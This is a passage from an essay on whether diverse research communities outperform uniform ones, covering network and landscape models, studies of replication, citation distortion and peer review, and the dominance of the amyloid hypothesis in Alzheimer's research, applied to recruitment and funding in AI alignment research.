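Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In the densest network, everyone saw everyone's results. In the sparsest, a ring, researchers saw only their own results and those of their two neighbours. The ring reached the right answer more often but took much longer. When he tested every possible network of up to six people, those with fewer links were generally more reliable. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few people, and the others carry on collecting data that can correct the mistake. Good results also spread slowly, which explains the delay.

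*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) shows why it would usually be a mistake for alignment researchers to read less of each other's work. Zollman's two treatments succeeded at rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 per cent when the better rate was 0.51, and disappeared by 0.525. Larger batches of data also reduced the advantage. With 100 researchers and the original rates, the ring was right 100 per cent of the time and the dense network 99.12 per cent, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the dense network.

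Limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, each round produces little data, and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to share less data when data are scarce. They prefer having some stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep testing an unpopular option, or a rule that nobody drops an option before a certain amount of evidence is in. Either would let everyone use all the available results. Transient diversity helped in all the models they discuss.

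People can also mislead one another by sharing conclusions without the evidence behind them. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a survey of this research, describes a game in which people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose you are fourth, have drawn two blue and one red, and have heard three people say "red". You should say "red" too, since the first person must have drawn at least two reds. But the third person would have said "red" whatever she had drawn. Everyone after you will also say "red", so many identical answers may rest on very few draws.

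An insider complained that members of university effective altruism groups defer to organisations on which causes matter most. This resembles the marble game more than the doctors' trials. Those members would get more evidence from reading more alignment papers, but might get hardly any from hearing more people endorse the same conclusion.

### Does diversity trump ability?

The best-known argument for varied groups goes further than Zollman's. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, summed up their result as "diversity trumps ability". *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* lists uses of this result outside mathematics: a presentation to NASA, support for a diversity requirement at UCLA and a brief to the US Supreme Court.

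The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions. Each solution has a value, and one is better than all the others. A "problem solver" is a rule that starts from any solution and returns a solution. The theorem's conditions are as follows.

- A solver never returns anything worse than its starting point, and running it a second time changes nothing.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
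- From every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average result than any other.

The theorem concerns N solvers drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed and every type having some chance of selection. It states that, with probability one, there are numbers N and N1 ≤ N such that N1 randomly drawn solvers do better together than the N1 individually best of the N.

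The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value. She illustrates the corrected proof with a die whose faces stand for six solvers, with solver 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce all six solvers, and by the third condition all six together always find the best solution. Choosing the fifty best solvers from 10,000 throws, however, will almost certainly give fifty copies of solver 1, which can do no more than a single copy. The varied group wins because it contains every solver, including solver 1, while the other group contains only solver 1.

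No employer faces such a choice. A real team of top performers consists of different people, who can divide the work even if they trained together. Because of Thompson's objection, the theorem can't serve as evidence for any hiring policy, including one that would bring more varied people into alignment research.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each given a random value. A solver has three step sizes between 1 and 20. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of its steps helps. Out of 6,840 possible solvers, ten chosen at random did better together than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. She reasoned that if diversity were the cause, the most diverse groups possible should do better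 still, but in her tests they did worse than the median random group.

The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, repeat its main point, that varied groups do better on hard problems because they consider a wider range of solutions. The explanation depends heavily on how one measures diversity. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which compares solvers position by position, so it treats solvers with the steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both can make the same moves.

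The samples Thompson prints support Singer on this point. Her ten best solvers have 10 different step sizes among them, while her ten random solvers have 19 of the possible 20. A group gets stuck at a point only if none of its steps leads to a better one. When the values are random, this happens at about one point in 11 for a group with 10 step sizes and one in 20 for a group with 19. The random group has roughly half as many places to get stuck, so variety seems to explain its success, if variety means the range of moves available to the group.

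Hong and Page's result is far from a general law. Thompson notes that a solver that checked all 2,000 points would beat every team, but the simulation doesn't include one. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. For alignment research, the models are useful for explaining how experts with similar methods can get stuck in the same places, though they don't estimate how often this happens.

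### Search on a rugged landscape

Modellers use NK landscapes to study problems made up of linked yes-or-no decisions, where a team can get stuck at a local optimum. Each possible strategy is a point on the landscape, and its height is its quality, the average of the contributions from its N decisions. K is the number of other decisions that affect each contribution. When K is zero, the landscape has a single peak. As K increases, more peaks appear, and a person who only walks uphill will probably stop on one of the lower ones.

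In August 2026, Fazelpour and colleagues used such landscapes to study what happens when scientists all take advice from the same AI tool. They placed 100 agents on landscapes with 20 decisions, which allow just over a million strategies, and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. The agents started from random strategies, and in the main simulations each could experiment with 10 of the 20 decisions. In each round, an agent had a one in ten chance of looking at its linked colleagues and copying the most successful one. Otherwise it either changed a decision itself or asked the AI tool. It kept any change that improved its score.

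The tool could advise on only half of the decisions. For that half, it gave everyone the settings that the most successful agent was using, whether or not they suited how the person asking had set the other half.

Fazelpour and colleagues measured variety by counting the decisions on which each pair of agents differed and summing the counts over the whole run. Uniform advice reduced variety by 25 per cent on average, but sometimes this did no harm. In the main simulations, each decision's contribution depends on ten decisions, including itself. When at least eight of the ten were in the same half of the strategy, the halves were nearly separate problems, and low or moderate use of the advice led to better final strategies. When seven or fewer were in the same half, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use made the results worse.

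Part of the harm came from premature convergence, in which agents copied an early leader and settled on its local peak. The rest came from advice that didn't suit an agent's other decisions, which brought no improvement and used up a round in which the agent could have explored. The advice was also worse for more capable communities. It still brought a small benefit at the end when each agent could experiment with only 5 decisions, but the early gains often turned into losses when each could experiment with 15.

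Varying the advice by copying a random member of the top tenth instead of the single leader helped only when the two halves were nearly separate. Advice that accounted for each agent's strategy helped in a much wider range of conditions. But the simulated tool had exact information about the effect of every change, which no real adviser has.

The study models AI advice, and recruitment may work differently. A mentor or syllabus that passes on the field's most successful methods somewhat resembles the uniform tool. But the simulated agents begin with random strategies and different skills, so the community starts out varied and loses its variety later. Recruitment through one worldview would make people similar before the search began. A model of that would need agents that start out similar, and we can't infer from these results how much worse they would do.

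### Which conditions hold for alignment?

Zollman's 2025 survey finds broad agreement that variety helps with difficult problems and matters little for easy ones. Pöyhönen's *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2017) reached the same conclusion with a different kind of landscape model. A problem is difficult if the options are hard to tell apart or if the landscape has many misleading peaks. Several laboratory experiments with human groups also support this conclusion, though studies of working research communities are a better test.

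Some alignment questions are much easier to test than others. Researchers can test whether a training method reduces reward hacking in a current model by running many trials and comparing the scores, so a uniform community should usually get the answer right. It is much harder to test whether the method would still work on a far more capable system, because the evidence is indirect and sparse, so variety should help more with that question.

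Some of the field's choices also seem closely linked. Singer and Garzino Demo observe that most alignment research asks how to make one superintelligent system pursue acceptable goals, though the works they cite date from 2014 to 2023, so this may have changed. If this framing were wrong, a researcher might have to change the threat model (the account of what could go wrong), the experiments and the proposed remedy together before seeing any benefit. Changing only one of them could make things look worse, as it does on a rugged landscape.

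It is less clear that the field is small enough for Zollman's network effect to matter. In the simulations, sparse communication gave much of an advantage only in groups far smaller than the field, which had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. But only a handful of teams may be working on any one question, and teams that use the same models and data provide fewer independent tests than there are teams.

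The same growth strengthens Kitcher's argument for dividing the work. The field's 600 technical researchers have probably already made the easiest gains on the popular approaches, so a few more people should be worth more on a neglected approach than on a crowded one. The field also has something like Kitcher's planner, because a single foundation supplies most of its donated money. That foundation could support approaches it considers unlikely to succeed, as the planner would. If it funded only the applications it ranked highest, it could exclude those approaches without intending to.

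In all these models, researchers can recognise a good answer, which may not be true in alignment. Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. Hong and Page's solvers agree on the value of every solution, and the agents in Fazelpour and colleagues' model see the true score of any change. Even Zollman's doctors, who have to learn from noisy results, can tell whether a patient recovered. Alignment researchers often have no such test for systems that don't yet exist. A varied community might therefore produce the right idea and fail to notice it, which would make the benefit of variety smaller than the models suggest. A uniform community would be no better at noticing its mistakes.

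In these models, variety means variety in what people try. Zollman warns that this has a complicated relationship with demographic diversity, and the same caution applies to diversity of worldview. On this account, recruiting from one movement makes the search worse if it leaves a promising approach with too few people to make progress, or none at all. If the recruits think poorly of that approach but somebody still pays a couple of dozen people to pursue it, the loss could be as small as the 5 percentage points in the worked example.

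## What do studies of real research communities show?

Unlike Zollman's simulated doctors, real researchers have reputations and grants to protect. Studies of working scientists can show whether close-knit groups go wrong more often, and how. Most of these studies come from biomedicine, where databases record who tested a claim, by what method and with what result.

### Agreement within a close-knit group

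The largest study, *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019), examined claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. The claims came from a database that lists the papers for and against each one. The study compared them with the results of LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots had tested thousands of compounds on cells. The two sources had 51,292 claims in common. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' results showed an effect in the same direction.

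A false claim can pass this test by chance about half the time. The published claims passed 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent when the researchers paired claims with results at random. The pass rate was 60.4 per cent for claims where the robots' experiments showed a consistent effect across different cells, doses and durations.

Papers with at least one author in common reported the same direction of effect in 98.9 per cent of 2,514 pairs, compared with 88.9 per cent of 20,846 pairs by entirely separate teams. Disagreement was about ten times as common between separate teams. This difference could mean that close colleagues share a reliable method, or that they repeat the same mistake.

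To find out which, Danchev and colleagues looked at 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent effect in the robots' experiments. They scored each claim for social independence, based on the proportion of authors that each pair of papers shared. Two three-author papers with one author in common have five different authors between them, so their overlap is 1/5, or 0.2, and their independence is 0.8. They scored overlap in methods and in references the same way. They also measured centralisation, which is high when a few people wrote most of the papers on a claim.

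They then rescaled each measure to run from 0, the lowest value in the sample, to 1, the highest. The odds of replication are the chance that a claim replicates divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 6 therefore means the odds are six times as high for the most independent claims in the sample as for the least independent. The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean if a claim at the bottom of the scale had a 50 per cent chance of replicating.

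| Measure | Odds ratio, lowest to highest value | Chance at the highest value, if 50% at the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.20 | 96% |
| Social independence | 6.31 | 86% |
| Methodological independence | 6.30 | 86% |
| Independence of references | 5.53 | 85% |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 26% |

Most real comparisons cover only part of the scale. Moving a tenth of the way up the scale for social independence, for example, would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 55 per cent. We cannot multiply the ratios together, because each comes from a separate analysis and the measures overlap. For instance, people who publish together also tend to use the same techniques and read the same papers. When the researchers put all the measures into one model, centralisation and support in the literature accounted for most of the effect of the others.

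If only a centralised group had studied a claim, its predicted chance of replicating was about the same as that of a claim from a single paper, even when many papers supported it. An outsider who counted those papers would have been far too confident in the claim.

These data can't prove that independence improves research, since sound claims may attract more independent teams. There is some sign of this in the study, because the claims that later gained strong support were already better when only one team had tested them. Their first papers matched the robots' results 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent for claims that mostly rested on one paper.

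This is evidence for the last link in the four-link argument about alignment, that researchers miss something true, because a group that keeps confirming its own error is missing something. But the study has no data on what the scientists believed or how they entered the field, so it doesn't test the earlier links.

### How a weak claim became an accepted fact

A close-knit group can also persuade people outside it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce a protein, beta amyloid, that then damages the fibres. At least 200 articles had called this likely or established. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

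Four papers with supporting experimental data, all from one laboratory, had become the standard references. Six others contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the citations to all ten.

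The laboratory behind the four supportive papers also wrote two of the critical ones, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the imbalance. One of those two critical papers was never cited again by the laboratory's researchers, though they cited other experimental papers on the subject 104 times.

Review articles then spread the claim. Greenberg counted about 220,000 chains of supportive citations, in which one paper cites another that cites a third, and so on. Of these chains, 95 per cent passed through four reviews by one research group, none of which reported new data. Some statements also became more certain as people repeated them. One early paper suggested that the amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it as showing that the deposits come before other damage.

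Much of this could happen without dishonesty. Greenberg suggests that the claim may have spread through an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view, as in the marble game. Many authors may never have heard of the critical papers, since no review mentioned their data. He also simulated a literature in which everyone who made the claim cited the contrary evidence available at the time, and there five of the six critical papers became standard references too.

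The distortions also appeared in grant applications. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 27 funded proposals and received nine. Eight of them cited the evidence selectively or presented guesses as facts. He had no rejected proposals for comparison, so we can't tell whether this helped the applicants. But the proposals do show how a mistaken consensus could influence the choice of experiments, which is part of the third link, the claim that funding and review keep a field narrow.

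Greenberg studied only one claim, about a disease he works on himself, and did no experiments to test it. He showed that scientists were more confident than the evidence justified, but the claim could still be true. His study also does not show how often such distortions happen. Researchers on the alignment forums could similarly come to treat a speculation as an assumption if they relied on the same few summaries, even if they held different worldviews.

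### Why outsiders stay away

Contrary results are more likely to appear if people from other fields join in. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a subfield after a leading scientist dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They found the small subfields around each scientist's recent papers with software that groups articles by content, regardless of who wrote or cited them. They then compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

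After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield than the comparison group would suggest, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. These figures leave out the dead scientist's own papers. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, a change too small to distinguish clearly from zero. Within five years, the extra papers by non-collaborators had offset the collaborators' decline.

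Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from established rivals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent in biomedicine, but no more that ended up in the least cited quarter. But the newcomers didn't generally overturn what researchers in the subfield already believed.

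Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that eminent scientists had used their power to keep others out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 scientists had sat on an NIH funding panel and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Non-collaborators published about 13 per cent more in the subfield after the death of a scientist with an above-average citation record, but only about 4 per cent more after the death of a less cited one.

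Even after the death, fewer newcomers entered subfields where researchers worked on very similar questions, cited mainly one another or often published together. Growth was also weaker where former collaborators held a large share of the funding or sat on NIH panels. The researchers regard this evidence as suggestive, because these subfields may differ in other ways and several of the results were not statistically significant. Danchev and colleagues saw a related pattern in the drug-gene research. When the first team to confirm a claim shared authors with the original team, a few people usually went on to dominate work on it.

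This is the best evidence for the third link, because comparing each field with its own past and with a matched group of fields indicates what would probably have happened otherwise. It suggests that a field can discourage rival approaches even if nobody tries to block them. A prominent alignment researcher might have that effect on academics who would otherwise bring in methods from other fields. But the result may not apply to alignment research, since Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. High citation counts also don't prove that the newcomers were right.

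Outsiders who do apply for funding must get past reviewers. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 short proposals on endocrine disease to score from 1 to 10. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

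Boudreau and colleagues found that the reviewers closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so we can treat this as cause and effect. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws. Their result is evidence against the assumption that insiders favour their own kind of work. They contrast it with Danielle Li's study of NIH panels, which found that applicants who cited panel members were more likely to win a grant. Those panels could see the applicants' names. Alignment funders often know their applicants too, so Li's result may be the better guide to how they decide.

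The result on novelty is less secure. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had not appeared together in any earlier biomedical paper. In their main analysis, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale. Proposals in the most novel fifth accounted for most of that gap. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

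However, the study could randomize only the reviewers. It could not vary a proposal's novelty without changing other things about it, so the most novel proposals may also have been less promising. The estimate depends on statistical adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record and how the proposal was written, and it uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without those adjustments, the gap shrinks to 0.25 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove misleading differences, but a reader who doubts the adjustments has little reason to believe the penalty is large.

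The experiment therefore only modestly supports the third link, but it does show that the choice of reviewers matters a great deal. When the researchers ranked the proposals by the closest expert's score alone, the average proposal moved about 32 places out of 150. So a funder that uses the same few reviewers every year will keep excluding some proposals that other competent people would have chosen.

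### When everyone uses the same tools

Researchers who have never met can still become alike if they use the same tools. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and checked its classifications against experts' judgements. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

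To measure variety, Hao and colleagues had another model turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then drew samples of papers and measured how wide a region each sample covered. The regions were 4.63 per cent narrower for AI-assisted papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. They also report that scientists engaged 22 per cent less with one another's work. They think AI draws people towards problems that already have plenty of data.

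If they are right, scientists can collectively narrow a field by each making a sensible career choice. But AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so their narrower range doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed. Scientists also choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already prefer popular problems. Most of the period studied came before large language models, so the figures mainly describe older AI methods.

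But AI can also draw researchers towards neglected subjects. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins whose shapes biologists didn't know. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins whose structures were already known. They saw no similar shift in early drug development. AlphaFold may have increased basic research on these proteins because it supplied information that had been missing.

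Alignment researchers study AI models and also use them to write code and suggest experiments, so popular models could steer many teams towards the same ideas, much as the uniform adviser did in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations. Researchers may also favour questions that current models make easy to test over harder questions about future systems. In either case, the tool would limit the hypotheses that people propose, much as a worldview does in the second link.

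Teams that study the same models can also make the same mistake. To look inside a model, researchers need its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so outside teams often use the same few models with public weights. If one of those models has an odd feature left over from training, ten teams may all find it and conclude that AI systems in general have it.

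A standard formula shows how much this can weaken the evidence. If n teams make equally large errors with a pairwise correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent teams. With ten teams and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8 teams, and adding more teams could never raise it above 2. If the teams used more varied models and the correlation fell to 0.1, the figure for ten teams would rise to about 5.3. These correlations are invented, but the example shows why Danchev and colleagues were right to measure independence of methods as well as of authors.

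### Psychology and the missing test of worldview

None of these studies isolates the effect of recruiting people by worldview. Danchev's and Azoulay's teams knew who had worked with whom, but not what those people valued or why they had entered the field. The closest evidence comes from social psychology, where most researchers are on the political left.

In 2015 José Duarte and five colleagues argued in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* that social psychologists' political uniformity affects which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. They gave the example of research on prejudice, where psychologists had long concluded that conservatives were more prejudiced than liberals but had mostly asked about groups that tend to be on the left. When later researchers also asked about groups on the right, they found that liberals and conservatives were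 similarly intolerant of people whose values they opposed.

If this account is right, a shared outlook made one set of questions seem natural and the field reached a misleading conclusion, which illustrates the second and fourth links together. But Duarte and colleagues picked their examples to support an argument, so the examples can't show how common the problem is.

The journal published replies from other scholars. In their response, Duarte and colleagues reported that nearly all of these scholars accepted that the field was politically uniform and that this sometimes harmed its research. Most of the disagreement was over whether recruiting more conservatives would help, and Duarte and colleagues conceded that it might be harder than they had thought.

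Diego Reinero and colleagues, including Duarte's co-author Jarret Crawford, tested part of the argument in 2020, in *Is the political slant of psychology research related to scientific replicability?* They asked people from across the political spectrum to judge whether the summaries of 194 psychology papers leaned left or right. Other researchers had already tried to replicate the findings in these papers. Liberal-leaning papers replicated about as often as conservative-leaning ones. The team found modest evidence that papers with a strong slant in either direction had less reliable results.

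This counts against the idea that a politically uniform field mainly produces false findings that favor its own side. It is much weaker evidence about missing hypotheses, because replications only test studies that someone has already run. If no psychologist had asked about groups on the right, the old conclusion about prejudice could have passed every replication.

Even the evidence from psychology doesn't show how much of the agreement within a field comes from recruitment and how much develops afterwards. A field may attract people who already agree, newcomers may adopt their colleagues' views, and those who disagree may leave. To tell these apart, researchers would need to record people's views before they join and follow them for years, including those who leave.

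## What happened when one hypothesis dominated Alzheimer's research?

Alzheimer's research has a fuller record than social psychology. One explanation of the disease has led the field since the early 1990s, and scientists with other explanations have long complained that it crowded them out. By 2026, drug trials had tested both the leading explanation and some of its rivals.

According to the amyloid hypothesis, Alzheimer's begins when protein fragments called beta-amyloid build up in the brain. As Reitz (2012) describes it in *Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, the fragments form plaques between nerve cells, tangles of another protein (tau) appear inside the cells, the cells die, and dementia follows. If this is right, a drug that clears amyloid early enough should slow or prevent the disease.

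### The evidence that launched it

Cells make beta-amyloid by using two enzymes to cut up a larger protein called APP. The second enzyme can leave fragments of slightly different lengths, and the longer ones stick together more readily. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, geneticists traced an inherited form of Alzheimer's that begins before age 65 to three genes. One encodes APP, and the other two encode presenilins, which form the cutting part of the second enzyme. In *The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease at 25 years*, Selkoe and Hardy (2016) note that all the dominant mutations that cause early-onset Alzheimer's alter either APP or this enzyme.

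Chromosome 21 provides something close to an experiment. It carries the APP gene, and people with Down's syndrome, who have three copies of the chromosome, invariably develop the brain changes of Alzheimer's. A few people have an extra piece of chromosome 21 that doesn't include APP, and they have features of Down's syndrome but don't get Alzheimer's. A few others have an extra copy of APP alone, and they get Alzheimer's, typically in their mid-fifties, without having Down's syndrome. Carriers of a rare mutation that lowers amyloid production throughout life have a reduced risk of the disease.

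Selkoe and Hardy both helped to formulate the hypothesis, but these cases are hard to explain unless amyloid plays some causal role. The inherited early form accounts for only about 5 per cent of Alzheimer's cases, though, so the mutations prove that too much amyloid can cause the disease but not that it usually does. The evidence for the common late form is less direct. A gene variant called ApoE4, which contributes to more than 40 per cent of cases, slows the clearance of amyloid from the brain.

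The hypothesis also gave focus to a field that had previously had dozens of unrelated theories, as *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2014 critique, acknowledges. Kuhn claimed the same benefit for shared frameworks, and the genetic discoveries were the kind of achievement he thought should win a framework followers. In the mid-1990s a biotechnology company engineered mice with a mutated human gene for amyloid. Plaques filled their brains and their memories failed, and removing the amyloid partly reversed the damage. Drug companies and hundreds of academics set out to treat patients the same way.

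### Findings that did not fit

In 1991 a pathologist reported amyloid plaques in elderly people who had died with no sign of dementia. Scientific American's *Alzheimer's, Inc*, an opinion article from 2021, says that up to 40 per cent of people in their seventies have amyloid deposits but normal cognition. Sceptics suspected that plaques were a by-product of whatever was killing the nerve cells. Selkoe and Hardy list this problem and several others, and reply to each.

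| Finding | Selkoe and Hardy's reply |
|---|---|
| Plaques match the severity of dementia less well than tangles do | Plaques come early and set off later changes, including tangles, that do the damage |
| Many people have plaques but no obvious dementia | Doctors often hadn't tested these people rigorously, and plaques may trap smaller, more toxic clumps of amyloid |
| Some studies found tangles before plaques | They may have missed faint plaques; APP mutations lead to tangles, but tau mutations don't lead to plaques |
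| Anti-amyloid drugs failed in trials | Some drugs barely reached the brain, many patients were already too ill, and in some trials up to a quarter had no amyloid |

The contrast between APP and tau mutations is good evidence about which change comes first. The argument about smaller clumps, called oligomers, is weaker, because it works only if researchers can say which oligomers are toxic. Bart De Strooper, a neuroscientist at University College London, argued in 2012 that researchers had no agreed description of oligomers, so different groups couldn't compare their results. Alzforum's *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025), a page of comments by researchers, reprints his summary. Each reply in the table is reasonable, but researchers who have a reply ready for every awkward result can take a very long time to change their minds.

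### How rival ideas lost out

In 2019, the health news site STAT published an investigation by the journalist Sharon Begley into how the field treated dissenters. In more than two dozen interviews, scientists with other ideas described how believers in the amyloid hypothesis had influenced which studies top journals published and who got grants, tenure and conference slots. Some spoke of a "cabal". Begley concluded that the amyloid camp was neither organised nor malicious, and that its members sincerely thought their approach was the surest way to an effective drug.

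Ruth Itzhaki, a molecular neurobiologist at the University of Manchester, met most of these obstacles. In 1991 she found herpes simplex virus, which causes cold sores, in the brains of elderly people who had died with Alzheimer's. She came to think that the infection might help cause the disease and that amyloid might be a consequence. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper before the *Journal of Medical Virology* accepted it. In 2010 a reviewer of one of her grant proposals complained that very few of her papers had appeared in the most highly regarded journals, so the earlier rejections now counted against her when she applied for funding.

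In 2004 Itzhaki applied for a fellowship from the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity that intended the award for work that might challenge orthodoxy. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks. Another gave her 3 out of 10 on key criteria because there was no conclusive evidence that the virus played a major role, though she wanted the money to look for such evidence. A third called the role of infections "a fringe topic". The two poor reviews were enough to get the application rejected.

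That same year a colleague persuaded the organisers of the association's annual conference to let her speak for ten minutes. She applied to speak every year, but they never again offered her more than a poster. When she advised on a proposed trial of an antiviral drug, a reviewer for a private foundation wrote that the approach lacked novelty.

Scientists with much better connections reported similar experiences. Rachael Neve, who co-led the 1987 discovery of the APP gene's role, said an NIH official told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or lose her grants. Nikolaos Robakis, who had also discovered a mutation behind early Alzheimer's, said one of his proposals that didn't involve amyloid scored so badly that the panel didn't discuss it.

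Investors followed the academics' advice. Raymond Tesi, who wanted to develop a drug against inflammation in the brain, told Begley that he could barely get a meeting without an amyloid project. He estimated that 90 per cent of spending by the NIH, industry and private foundations in 2015 was based on the assumption that removing amyloid was the way to succeed. Tesi runs a rival company, INmune Bio, and Begley's article gives no calculation for his figure. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of the drugs in trials a decade ago targeted amyloid. Both figures could be right if the amyloid trials were much larger than the others and academic grants were more concentrated on amyloid, but calling amyloid the largest target is safer than saying it received 90 per cent of the money.

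Daniel Alkon, a former NIH laboratory director, took drug companies a compound that seemed to restore connections between nerve cells. The first company he approached would consider it only if it was superb at stopping amyloid. A pharmaceutical scientist told Begley that companies were cautious because executives who back something unusual and fail may lose their jobs. Those whose amyloid drug fails keep theirs, because leading academics had recommended the approach. Executives who fear blame therefore have a reason to join a crowded approach, whereas researchers competing for a prize in Kitcher's model have a reason to leave one.

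Most of this is testimony from people who lost out, and most grant applications fail in any field. Measuring the bias would require comparing the success rates of equally good amyloid and non-amyloid proposals, which Begley couldn't do. But Itzhaki showed her some of the reviewers' comments, and Robakis had received NIH money continuously, so his complaint would be hard to dismiss as resentment.

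### The replies

Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California, a prominent supporter of the hypothesis, told Begley that more openness would not have sped up progress. He thought funders had a duty to choose the most promising studies and had done so. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard doubted that anyone had deliberately blocked other approaches, but he conceded that he was sure broader research would have left the field more advanced. Neither man can know what would have happened, but Selkoe's answer carries some weight because it went against his own side.

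Both thought the real problem was a shortage of money. The NIH's Alzheimer's budget was $425m in 2012 and $2.4bn in 2019. Kitcher's model partly supports this defence, since a very small community may do best to put everyone on the likeliest approach. But Alzheimer's researchers were running hundreds of trials against amyloid, and using a few of them to test other ideas would have taken little from the main programme. A tight budget can also make research narrower, because when panels can fund only a few proposals, one hostile reviewer is enough to get an unusual one rejected.

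The dispute became more hostile in 2025, when the journalist Charles Piller published *Doctored*, a book about fraud in Alzheimer's research. Piller also accused powerful supporters of the amyloid hypothesis of discouraging dissent. John Hardy of UCL, Selkoe's co-author, replied on Alzforum as "a named member of this cabal". He wrote that he had chosen genetics because it requires no assumption about the cause of a disease, and that he declared his support for the hypothesis when the mutations pointed to amyloid. He also disclosed consulting for three drug companies, two of which make anti-amyloid drugs now on the market.

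Some researchers who had criticised the amyloid hypothesis, or had met its gatekeepers, still thought Piller's account unfair. De Strooper joined the protest against Piller but denied belonging to any "amyloid community". He cited his own 2016 paper, which argued that a direct chain from amyloid to dementia is incompatible with what doctors see in patients. Malú Tansey, who studies inflammation, had told Begley that a senior colleague intimidated her in 2002 by announcing that inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She later focused on Parkinson's disease. Yet in 2025 she, Aisen, Selkoe, De Strooper and 21 others signed a letter defending the field against Piller.

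Piller (2025), in *Comments from Charles Piller regarding attacks on Doctored*, answered that he had never claimed amyloid was irrelevant. He objected that money and careers had come to depend on one idea, and that this made weak papers easier to publish if they agreed with it. He added that many of his critics relied on anti-amyloid drug makers or advocacy groups for funding.

The best-known fraud case in Charles Piller's *Doctored* concerns Sylvain Lesné of the University of Minnesota. In 2006 Lesné reported a form of amyloid that apparently caused memory loss when injected into rats, according to Chivers in *A review of Charles Piller's Doctored*. The paper's images turned out to show signs of manipulation. According to The Spectator Australia, the paper was retracted two years after Piller revealed the problem.

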